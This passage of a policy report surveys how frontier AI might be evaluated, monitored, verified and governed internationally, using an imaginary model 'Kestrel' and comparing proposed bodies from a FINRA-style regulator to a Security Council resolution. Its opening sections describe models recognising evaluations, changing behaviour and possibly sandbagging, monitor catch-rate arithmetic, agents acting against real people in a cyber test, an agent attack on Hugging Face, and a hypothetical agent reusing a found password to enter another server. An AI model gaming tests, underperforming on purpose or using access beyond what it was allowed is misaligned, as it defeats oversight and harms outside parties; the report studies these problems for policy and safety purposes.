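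The bigger difficulty is that many models suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Suspicion does not always change what a model does, but Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has found models altering their behaviour in some scenarios when they recognised an evaluation. Anthropic also warned that models could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, to improve their chances of release or reduce monitoring.

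This greatly weakens a pass mark for good behaviour. If evaluators put Kestrel through 1,000 independent trials and see no misconduct, they can be 95% confident that its rate of misconduct in such trials is below about 0.3%, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. But if Kestrel suspects a test in 96% of the trials, only 40 of them show how it acts when it suspects nothing. With the same confidence, a clean record in those 40 rules out only rates above about 7%. If Kestrel misbehaved in 5% of such trials, it would still have about a 13% chance of a clean record in all 40. Evaluators also could not be sure that Kestrel suspected nothing in those 40, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

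If Kestrel sabotages a colleague's work in a test, it can do so and sometimes does, whatever it believed about its situation. The standard should therefore treat a failure as strong evidence and a pass as weaker evidence that needs other support, such as records of the model's behavior in ordinary internal work.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic, as Anthropic has done by building scenarios from real internal transcripts, with matching infrastructure. But realism can conflict with safety. In one cyber evaluation, AISI gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, and began monitoring tests as they run. These precautions are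 clearly right, but they may also make it easier for a model to recognize that it is being tested.

### Which results trigger action, and which safeguards follow

A standard needs to state in advance what happens at each test result, or developers will interpret an awkward score after seeing it. OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first perplexity limit to focus on monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In practice, developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem.

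To test Kestrel for this, evaluators might get it to attempt 200 forbidden actions and count how many the monitor catches. If the monitor catches 190, or 95%, an agent that made 20 independent attempts would still have a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. Measurement alone cannot settle whether the pass mark should be 95%, 99% or 99.99%, because that depends on how much harm one missed action could do and how much risk people will accept.

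*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Kaplan acknowledged that models with lower loss can do more without writing their reasoning down, although he thinks the models that monitor them can improve as well. If he is wrong, a first limit based on monitorability could last a long time, because the condition for passing it would get harder to meet as models improve.

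If Kestrel misses the mark, the standard could require any of several safeguards. Companies have already adopted some of them:

- OpenAI writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system will remain safe, before RL runs that it expects to increase capability significantly, according to NDTV.
- Anthropic trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make theft harder, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports.
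- Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, it wants the US Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company.

A waiting period gives evaluators time to examine Kestrel before the developer can use it to design its successor. However, the developer has to decide which research counts as improving capability and which as safety work, and the two often overlap.

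### Classifying and reporting incidents

During internal use, a Kestrel agent finds a password in a log file and uses it to enter another team's server. A monitor stops it after four minutes and nothing is lost. If a standard defined incidents only by the harm they cause, the developer would have nothing to report. A standard that also classified incidents by which controls failed would be more useful, since the same failure on a different server could have been serious.

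The nuclear industry has long done something similar with the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which rates events from 1 to 7 by the harm to people and the environment and by how many layers of protection failed. An AI scale could rate incidents by whether the system acted outside its instructions, left its permitted environment or hid what it did, and by whether people outside the company were harmed. Kestrel's case would rank low but would still be recorded. The July attack on Hugging Face would rank much higher, although the damage was limited.

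Without an agreed scale, companies grade themselves. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own safety policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development. OpenAI did not confirm whether the attack had crossed that threshold.

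The standard would also need deadlines. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadline normally runs from when the developer discovers the incident, which creates a small incentive not to search thoroughly for incidents. Hugging Face had detected and contained the July intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. A victim should therefore be able to file a report too, without knowing whose system was responsible.

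### What outsiders can verify

So far Kestrel's developer has supplied most of the evidence. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI's perplexity figures came from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) contrasts AI with aircraft and nuclear enrichment plants, which inspectors can physically examine. Developers train models in data centres where outsiders can see very little.

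They can see some things. Advanced chips come from few manufacturers, so sales and shipping records give a rough count of how many a country or company has. A large data centre also needs buildings, cooling equipment and a grid connection, which show up in satellite images and electricity records. From these an inspector can estimate the most computing a site could have done:

Operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak actually used × time

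Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. With servers and cooling, they would draw about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But a run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 10,000 chips for the same time, and could easily fit in one part of a large data centre. Newer chips would need less space.

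McCandlish's disclosure puts most of the year's Claude models below 10²⁶ operations, where this method is harder to apply. Kaplan also argued that a developer with no limit on the pace of its research might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. But he said computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments and reinforcement learning. Chip counts can therefore show roughly who can compete at the frontier, though not which models they are building.

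Power use can show that chips are busy, and its pattern may offer clues about the kind of work. However, it cannot reliably distinguish Kestrel's training from work for customers, and it does not reveal the training data, the reward scheme or the model's behaviour. A satellite also could not detect someone copying the finished model onto a few disks and moving it to another country.

For these, an inspector needs the developer's internal records. The developer could save Kestrel's state at regular points during training and give the inspector a digital fingerprint of each saved state. The inspector would then pick some segments of the training at random, rerun them from the saved states, and check that the results match. If the developer had falsified 5% of the segments, checking 60 of them would expose it about 95% of the time. But small rounding differences between machines complicate the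 comparison, and the inspector needs access to data and model files that the developer guards closely. Reruns also cannot reveal an undeclared training run. To find one, the inspector would need chip counts or devices attached to the machines.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed combining several largely independent methods: security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and human sources such as whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually use these methods to verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. Their analysis covered work on thousands of high-end chips, so it is less useful for small projects.

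People inside a company can check things that no sensor can. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators the continuing access that Amodei proposed in September. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit group in California, used such access to review Anthropic's work. Anthropic gave METR internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff, and METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The finding was unflattering to Anthropic, which was calling for slower development.

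But Anthropic redacted much of the report before publication. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, and argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster. His reason is plausible, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR. This conflict between checking and secrecy will be harder to solve internationally than within one country. A rival government would probably not trust an American group the company had invited in, and might want its own inspectors, whom the company would have good reason to fear as spies.

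### Voluntary or enforceable standards

Kestrel has now met its monitoring target, completed the waiting period and passed its tests, with one minor incident on record, so its developer may release it. If Kestrel had failed, a law would require the developer to fix it or keep it off the market, but under a voluntary standard the developer could release it anyway, and might do so if a competitor was about to launch.

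The main argument for enforcement is that voluntary rules burden the companies that follow them most, and are weakest when a company has a lot to gain from breaking them. Amodei wrote on 30 November that putting the rules into law was the only way to ensure widespread compliance. OpenAI complained the same day that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help develop the tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

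Anthropic's slowdown shows how hard it is to verify a voluntary promise. The company announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. The delay may well be real, especially since the company had mentioned one in its filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. But a competitor deciding whether to slow down too would have to trust Anthropic's word.

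Brookings argues that governments should accept the companies' offer to develop standards only if the results are enforceable and civil society takes part in writing them. It gives the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. Countries that do not comply risk being blacklisted, which would damage them in financial markets. A similar penalty in AI could be loss of access to chips, models or customers. This could work well against a small country, but less well against the United States or China, which have most of the computing power.

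One argument for starting without enforcement is that it is faster. Altman said in September that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting. The exchange of loss figures supports this. OpenAI published its figures on 22 November, Microsoft soon followed, and Anthropic published on 4 December, all without a law. A treaty would have taken years. However, the companies had only disclosed numbers, and none had yet agreed to a shared limit that would stop it from training a model.

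A better reason for patience is that the tests are immature. Legislators chose 10²⁶ operations as a sensible threshold, and many of the models they presumably had in mind now fall below it. If they had written perplexity into law in November, Kaplan's objections would have come a month after the law. A voluntary standard is easier to correct than a law, but it is also easier to weaken, and the companies with the most expertise would have the most influence over its contents. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that even Anthropic's idea of good practice is still "woefully inadequate". A standard based on what the best companies already do might therefore be too low from the start.

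Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested starting with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition for selling a model, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Amodei wants a US agency with the power to block releases from the start. Hassabis's approach suits the parts of a standard that are still experimental, such as perplexity limits and tests of monitorability. It is harder to justify for incident reports and honest records, which do not require solving any scientific problem and which regulators need in order to improve the rest of the standard. Governments could make those compulsory now. For the experimental parts, they could set a date when voluntary tests become binding unless legislators decide otherwise. This would give companies a reason to help fix the tests instead of prolonging the argument about them.

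## Which international body would set and enforce the standards

If governments set a date for voluntary tests to become binding, somebody would have to run the tests, rule on the results and deal with developers who ignored the ruling. No international body can do this today, and the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue were not designed to.

Writing technical standards is the easiest part, because organisations already exist to do it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists several that the company takes part in, including an AI committee run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. American and Chinese standards organisations both belong to that committee. But its standards are voluntary, and it cannot inspect or penalise a developer. In 2026, executives and politicians proposed ways to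 supply these powers, most of them modelled on an institution from banking, stockbroking, aviation or nuclear energy.

### The forum discussed at Evian

On 17 June 2026, AI executives had lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, in Evian, France. Altman called for an international forum that would establish accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give nations a place to cooperate, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). The executives wanted the United States to lead and China to be excluded. Semafor reports that Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters afterwards that the countries and companies in the room were moving toward agreement on a forum for democracies. But the summit produced no specific framework, according to TechRound.

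Lehane also hoped common standards would help countries keep their access to frontier models. Foreign governments had a new reason to want this. The week before, the Trump administration had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, citing security.

Altman gave more detail in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE reports that the forum would include government representatives, independent technical experts and others, and would make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. According to Axios, the forum would certify countries and companies, using access to models and markets as leverage. It is unclear from the published accounts who would pay for the forum or how members would vote.

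Such leverage might work on a country that needs American models, but it would not work on the United States, which showed in June that it can cut off access by itself and could presumably do so again whatever the forum decided. The United States would therefore keep most of the power to enforce the standards.

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, likened the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20, a larger group of major economies, created the board in 2009 in response to the financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the European Union, and several international financial bodies. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, houses and largely funds the board's small staff. Members agree on policies by consensus, then review one another's progress and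 publish the results. The board's charter creates no legal obligations, and the board cannot fine a bank or overrule a regulator. When a country falls behind, the other members can embarrass it, and investors may take notice.

Peer pressure works tolerably well in finance because the participants do similar jobs. A former OECD official points out in IPS Journal that the Basel Committee on bank supervision depends on such pressure, and that AI has no equivalent. Few countries have an AI ministry, and the existing ones cannot investigate or sanction companies. In most countries, nobody can order a developer to hold back a model the way a bank supervisor can order a bank to hold more capital.

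The pressure would also be uneven. Most members of the Financial Stability Board have large banks whose failure would hurt the others, so each has reason to press the others and can be pressed itself. Frontier AI comes almost entirely from the United States and China, but China, although a member of the Board, would not be in the Evian forum. If the imaginary Kestrel came from a Chinese company, the forum could criticise China's government, but that government would not have agreed to listen.

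The IPS Journal article suggests one way to make peer review tougher. Under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, a technical body prepares an assessment of each country, and members approve it by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block it. This approach would be worth copying in almost any version of the forum.

### Hassabis's industry-funded standards body

At Evian, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for an American-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. He published a design for it on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. Brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its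 decisions.

The AI version would have a board that included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would probably provide most of the money, since the body would have to hire leading researchers and buy enough computing power for large tests. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether it was open or closed. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

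Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Where national security was involved, it would work with federal agencies and national laboratories. It would update the tests perhaps every three months and eventually write its own secret tests so that developers could not train for them. Once the process had proved reliable, a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if it judged one necessary.

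This is the most complete of the proposals and probably the quickest to set up. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Within three days of his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

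The proposal's international side is underdeveloped. Hassabis hoped an American body would become the starting point for shared global standards. Until those standards existed, French or Chinese developers would have to meet American rules to reach American customers, with no say in what the rules were. Other countries might accept this for a while, as they often do with American financial rules, or they might write conflicting rules of their own, which the companies want to avoid.

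The proposed AI body would differ from FINRA most in its funding. FINRA collects fees from more than 3,000 firms, so it can expel one without much damage to its budget. Only a handful of companies would fund the AI body, and each would know how much its contribution mattered. A fixed levy, set by law and collected by the government, would reduce this problem, though Hassabis did not propose one.

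Another weakness of the 30-day review is its timing. Like any check tied to release, it would have missed the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. About 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, addressed this gap in an open letter in October. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they want an international body to set containment standards for models with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a registry of significant incidents, which should eventually be public. Developers would initially keep frontier models off outside networks. This body would do less than Hassabis's, but it would act earlier, while a model is still inside the company.

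### Amodei's regulator and the aviation model

Amodei wants the government itself to have final authority. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to aircraft, cars and drugs, useful products that can kill many people if their makers are careless. He bases his proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs and can ground planes.

Under Amodei's proposal, any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would need outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government had authorised and inspected. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Amodei would limit this power to those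 four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

OpenAI's plan for American regulation, published about a week earlier, is much milder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release. If Kestrel failed its biology test, this evaluator could report the failure, while Amodei's regulator could keep Kestrel off the market.

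The FAA is a model for AI regulation, but its history also shows the danger of relying on companies to certify their own products. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would probably rely on developers even more at first, because most of the expertise is in the companies. China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the United States did, which is an argument for having more than one national regulator with the power to block a product.

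An American regulator could not certify safety for the world, so national regulators would need some way to work together. In aviation, they work through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency funded by its 193 member states. Its council of 36 states adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote. Each country then writes a standard into its own law or notifies ICAO that its rules will differ. ICAO audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but it cannot ground a plane or fine anyone.

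Other countries enforce the standards, because they can refuse to let planes land. In 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating. Mexico still controlled its own aviation, but its airlines could not add routes to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in 2023. This is perhaps the most attractive existing model for AI, since it combines common standards with national control and some means of enforcement.

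But airlines have to land their planes in a country to serve it, so its government can keep unsafe ones out. An AI developer can serve foreign users from a data centre at home. Their governments can block a commercial service, but they can hardly block an open model that people have already downloaded. Closing a market also does not stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally. Aviation regulators have decades of accident reports to learn from, and the physics of flight does not change, whereas tests for AI can go out of date within months.

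### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei proposed an international coalition of democracies that would coordinate their AI rules. Members would share chips and the machines that make them, and would deny both to adversaries. They would defend one another against attacks that use AI, share the economic benefits, and reject the use of AI for repression at home. The coalition would have no authority over its members. Amodei hoped that the advantages of joining and the disadvantages of staying out would gradually draw in other countries, ideally the whole world.

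The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on American components, so a few governments acting together can make it much harder for an outsider to build frontier AI. PYMNTS compares the result to a NATO for AI, which seems fair, since the plan is at least as much about military advantage as about safety.

The coalition's effort to deny China chips would also make it harder to reach the worldwide agreements that Amodei requested at the Security Council, because China would have little reason to admit the coalition's inspectors. One could argue that rivals bargain more seriously from a position of weakness, and the United States and the Soviet Union did reach arms agreements while competing hard. But those agreements limited both sides, while the coalition as Amodei described it would leave its own members free to develop AI as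 fast as they liked unless they agreed otherwise.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, started from the UN instead, launching a joint statement at its headquarters on 21 September, two days before the Security Council meeting. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text, which carried 22 names at its launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may be why some reports counted 22 countries.

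The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The statement stayed open for others to join, and more than 30 countries had signed by 13 October, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026). Komaitis would rather connect many national evaluators than create one institution.

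The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, but they did not ask for a pause or a slowdown.

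Most of the difficult choices are still open. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement creates no agency, sets no thresholds and establishes no compulsory testing regime. The statement also leaves membership, funding and penalties for later. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into data centres, or only publishing methods that national institutes might use. Calling states together when a model crosses a threshold would guarantee a meeting but no further action. The statement calls for mandatory testing but addresses that demand to companies, which cannot bind their competitors.

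InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that Stubb told Politico he would personally like a new body within the UN, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that he had left the form open because some countries are wary of the UN. He hoped the United States and China would join. Støre thought the G7 and G20 could move the discussion forward because they are more focused than the UN.

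The German group AlgorithmWatch objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the US government could act at once by enforcing existing EU legislation and laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. Nothing in the call prevents this, and prosecutors can investigate an attack that has already happened without a new institution. Existing laws are less useful for dealing with a risky model before any violation has occurred.

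A new institution could start without the United States and China, but it would have little to inspect because most of the leading AI developers are in those two countries. The signatories have some leverage as customers, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes machines needed to produce advanced chips. They may not be willing to use that leverage against the United States.

### Why AI is harder to inspect than uranium

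Støre has also compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that Altman had said in February that the world might need something like the IAEA that could respond quickly to change. Of the usual models for such a body, the IAEA is the only one that sends its own inspectors into other countries to check for a danger to the world.

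The IAEA dates from 1957, and its member states fund it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, requires all its members except five recognised nuclear powers to accept the agency's inspections. A government declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then count and weigh the material, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moves it between visits. They check whether enough material for a bomb has gone missing. The agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Many states have also accepted an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit places the government has not declared as nuclear sites.

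If the accounts do not match, the agency cannot punish the country, but its board of 35 states can report the country to the Security Council, which decides what to do. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The board reported Syria in 2011 over an undeclared reactor, though Russia and China voted against it, and the Council took no action.

The biggest difficulty in applying this to AI is deciding who would face inspection. The treaty exempts five countries from compulsory inspection, though they allow some inspections voluntarily. These five, which include the United States and China, also hold vetoes in the Security Council. An AI agency with the same exemption would inspect almost every country except those that build frontier models.

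AI models also differ from uranium. Uranium is hard to produce and cannot be copied, and its enrichment level gives inspectors a fairly clear sign of its purpose. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3% to 5%, while weapons typically need about 90%. No comparable measure shows what a frontier model will be used for, since the same model can repair a hospital's software or break into it. A thief can also copy a model and leave the original in place. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, but counting them reveals little about a particular model.

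Nuclear inspectors also deal mainly with governments, or with utilities that governments control closely, so private AI companies would fear spying more. The difference is one of degree, since the IAEA has to protect commercial information too.

Altman's comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency is stronger politically than technically. The Soviet Union and the United States both joined the agency in 1957, during the Cold War, which suggests that rivals can support a common inspector when they share a fear. But they mostly feared other countries getting the bomb, whereas with AI each rival would have to accept checks on itself.

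### The Security Council acting alone

The Security Council could avoid the slow negotiation of a treaty by using Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Once the Council finds a threat to international peace, Chapter VII lets it issue binding orders, even to states that had no vote.

The Security Council did this in Resolution 1540, in April 2004. Two months earlier, the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad through a private network. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons applied mainly to governments, which left a gap for smugglers and terrorists. The Council closed it by unanimously ordering all states to ban non-state groups from acquiring such weapons, to guard dangerous materials and to control exports. Each state had to write its own laws. A committee of the Council's members reviews reports from governments and helps to match countries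 that need help with those that offer it, but it cannot punish a state whose laws are inadequate.

An AI resolution could follow the same plan. The Council could order every state to make frontier developers test their models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, with a committee to follow up. It could also appoint inspectors, as it did in Iraq in 1991, although Iraq had just lost a war and was in a weak position to refuse. The Council could do all this within weeks if its members agreed.

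The five permanent members of the Security Council would almost certainly not agree to a resolution on AI modelled on Resolution 1540. That resolution required little change from them, because it was aimed at smugglers and terrorists and called for controls they largely had already. An AI resolution would most affect companies in the United States and China. The United States has already rejected centralised international control of AI and could veto the resolution. China supports global governance but has never said it would let outsiders inspect its laboratories on the Council's orders.

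Even after a resolution had passed, punishing a state that broke the rules would take another vote, and the United States or China could veto any measure against itself. American negotiators saw this problem in 1946. Their Baruch Plan for atomic energy would have removed the veto over punishments, but the Soviet Union would not agree. An AI agency that reported violations to the Security Council, as the IAEA does, would have the same weakness.

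A narrower resolution has a better chance of passing. Washington and Beijing both have reasons to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing frontier models or using them to make biological weapons. A resolution on that would closely resemble Resolution 1540, but it would not regulate the developers' own conduct. The Council's mandate is limited to peace and security, so it is poorly suited to dealing with lost jobs or discrimination. The IPS Journal article reports that many members said in September that the Council's work should not impinge on that of other UN agencies.

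### How much power each design would move

The table orders the designs by how much legal authority they would take from countries, from least to most. It does not measure dependence, since a small country could keep all its legal powers and still rely on Washington for access to models. The position of the Finnish and Norwegian institution is the least certain. It belongs near the bottom if it has its own inspectors, but it would move up several places if national institutes did all the checking.

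| Design | Members | Funding | Means of enforcement | Power leaving national hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amodei's aviation-style regulator | One country's government, with authorised testers | Not specified | Blocks or reverses a release | None |
| 2. Hassabis's standards body | A US board with technical experts and open-source representatives | Mostly industry | Voluntary review at first, later a condition of entry to the US market | None goes abroad, but a partly private body gains influence |
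| 3. Evian forum, if it worked like the Financial Stability Board | Democracies, led by the US | Not specified | Peer reviews and embarrassment | Almost none |
| 4. Amodei's coalition | Democracies at first, then others that meet its conditions | Not specified | Shares chips with members and denies them to adversaries | Little: members coordinate exports and rules but keep full authority |
| 5. The scientists' containment body | Not specified | Not specified | Standards and an incident registry; penalties not specified | Some: an international body writes the containment rules |
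| 6. Altman's version of the forum | Governments, technical experts and others, led by the US | Not specified | Certification, with access to models and markets as the reward | Some: the forum judges countries and companies |
| 7. Finnish and Norwegian institution | UN member states | Not specified | Verification, and meetings when models cross thresholds; penalties not specified | Potentially a lot, if it has its own inspectors |
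| 8. Binding Security Council resolution | Fifteen states decide for all 193 | UN budget, paid by member states | National laws that every state must pass, with sanctions possible | The most: states must obey without having consented, though five can veto |

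## How governments responded, and what they have agreed

None of these designs can work until governments adopt it. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. By early December, governments had made or sponsored four agreements on AI, none of which states a penalty for breaking it.

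### The American refusal

Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States at the Security Council meeting, replied to the executives. He supported international dialogue as long as it did not lead to global governance, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He said each country's elected representatives should make its rules. He also said prosperity would come from nations that adopt the technology and companies that build it responsibly, not from "a global regulator".

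Trump's reasons, which he had given the General Assembly the day before, had more to do with China. He said the United States was ahead "by a lot", meant to stay ahead, and would not stifle something that could become bigger than the Industrial Revolution. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* reports that he has also called the dangers of AI a "hoax" and compared warnings about them to those about climate change.

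According to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, Kratsios accepted that AI is speeding up and poses risks, but he did not think this justified a pause or new global structures. A government that accepts the risks and objects only to new global structures can still exchange test results and warnings with others.

Kratsios wanted the Council to focus on sharing best practices so that countries could build their own capacity. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". He has a point, since the UN's Scientific Panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. But they can hardly gain that expertise without access to frontier models, most of which belong to American companies.

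The United States has some practice to share. Tanner and colleagues describe a June 2026 executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

The United States will also sign international texts that commit it to little. At a summit in New Delhi in February, Kratsios said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. A day later, the United States was among the 86 countries that backed the summit's statement, although it had refused to sign the previous year's. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) notes that the New Delhi statement contained only voluntary initiatives. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the American signature as a sign that the industry approved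 of the text. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive and thought countries could build binding commitments on the statement.

### China and Russia

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He warned countries against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and making others take sides, according to ABC News. He said every country should be free to choose its AI and urged governments to promote open-source models. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework.

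All of this suits China. American export controls limit the chips it can buy, and the coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed would tighten them. Chinese open models are gaining users abroad, partly because they are cheap. China also already regulates algorithms and training data at home, so AI rules would be less of a change for its companies than for American ones. But Beijing gives up very little by supporting UN oversight while Washington is certain to block it.

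China is also building its own group. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues compare the agreement with a statement in favour of AI-led growth that the United States and 34 other countries signed in June.

Russia's position was closer to Washington's than to Beijing's. Its deputy ambassador told the Council that people must keep control of AI but that each state should decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He wanted international dialogue to be among governments and to proceed by consensus, which would let any one of them block it. Russia and the United States, two of the five countries with a veto in the Council, therefore both want to leave the controls to national governments.

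### Britain, France and Turkey

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, drew the opposite conclusion from the executives' speeches, arguing that governments should believe the people building AI when they say that preventing disaster cannot be left to them. He promised that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham had also called for in the General Assembly. Miliband's argument was partly economic. He said countries would get the full benefit of AI only if it was regulated.

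The G20 is a sensible place to try because the United States and China are both members. However, its declarations are not binding, and it works by consensus, so Britain would have to win over both Trump and Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, which is also a member. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports that Milei joined Trump in New York in rejecting any pre-emptive regulation.

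France wanted the rules made inside the UN. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to atomic energy at the start of the nuclear age, when countries had to regulate the technology to gain its benefits and avoid its worst effects. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey went further and called a common international legal framework "long overdue". The National reports that he also urged countries to speed up work on a UN convention on AI.

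Neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue has a mandate to write a treaty, although Erdoğan spoke as if diplomats were already drafting this convention. The closest existing treaty is a convention that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not set tests for frontier models. A UN convention would bind only the states that ratified it.

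### What African, Asian and Latin American governments said

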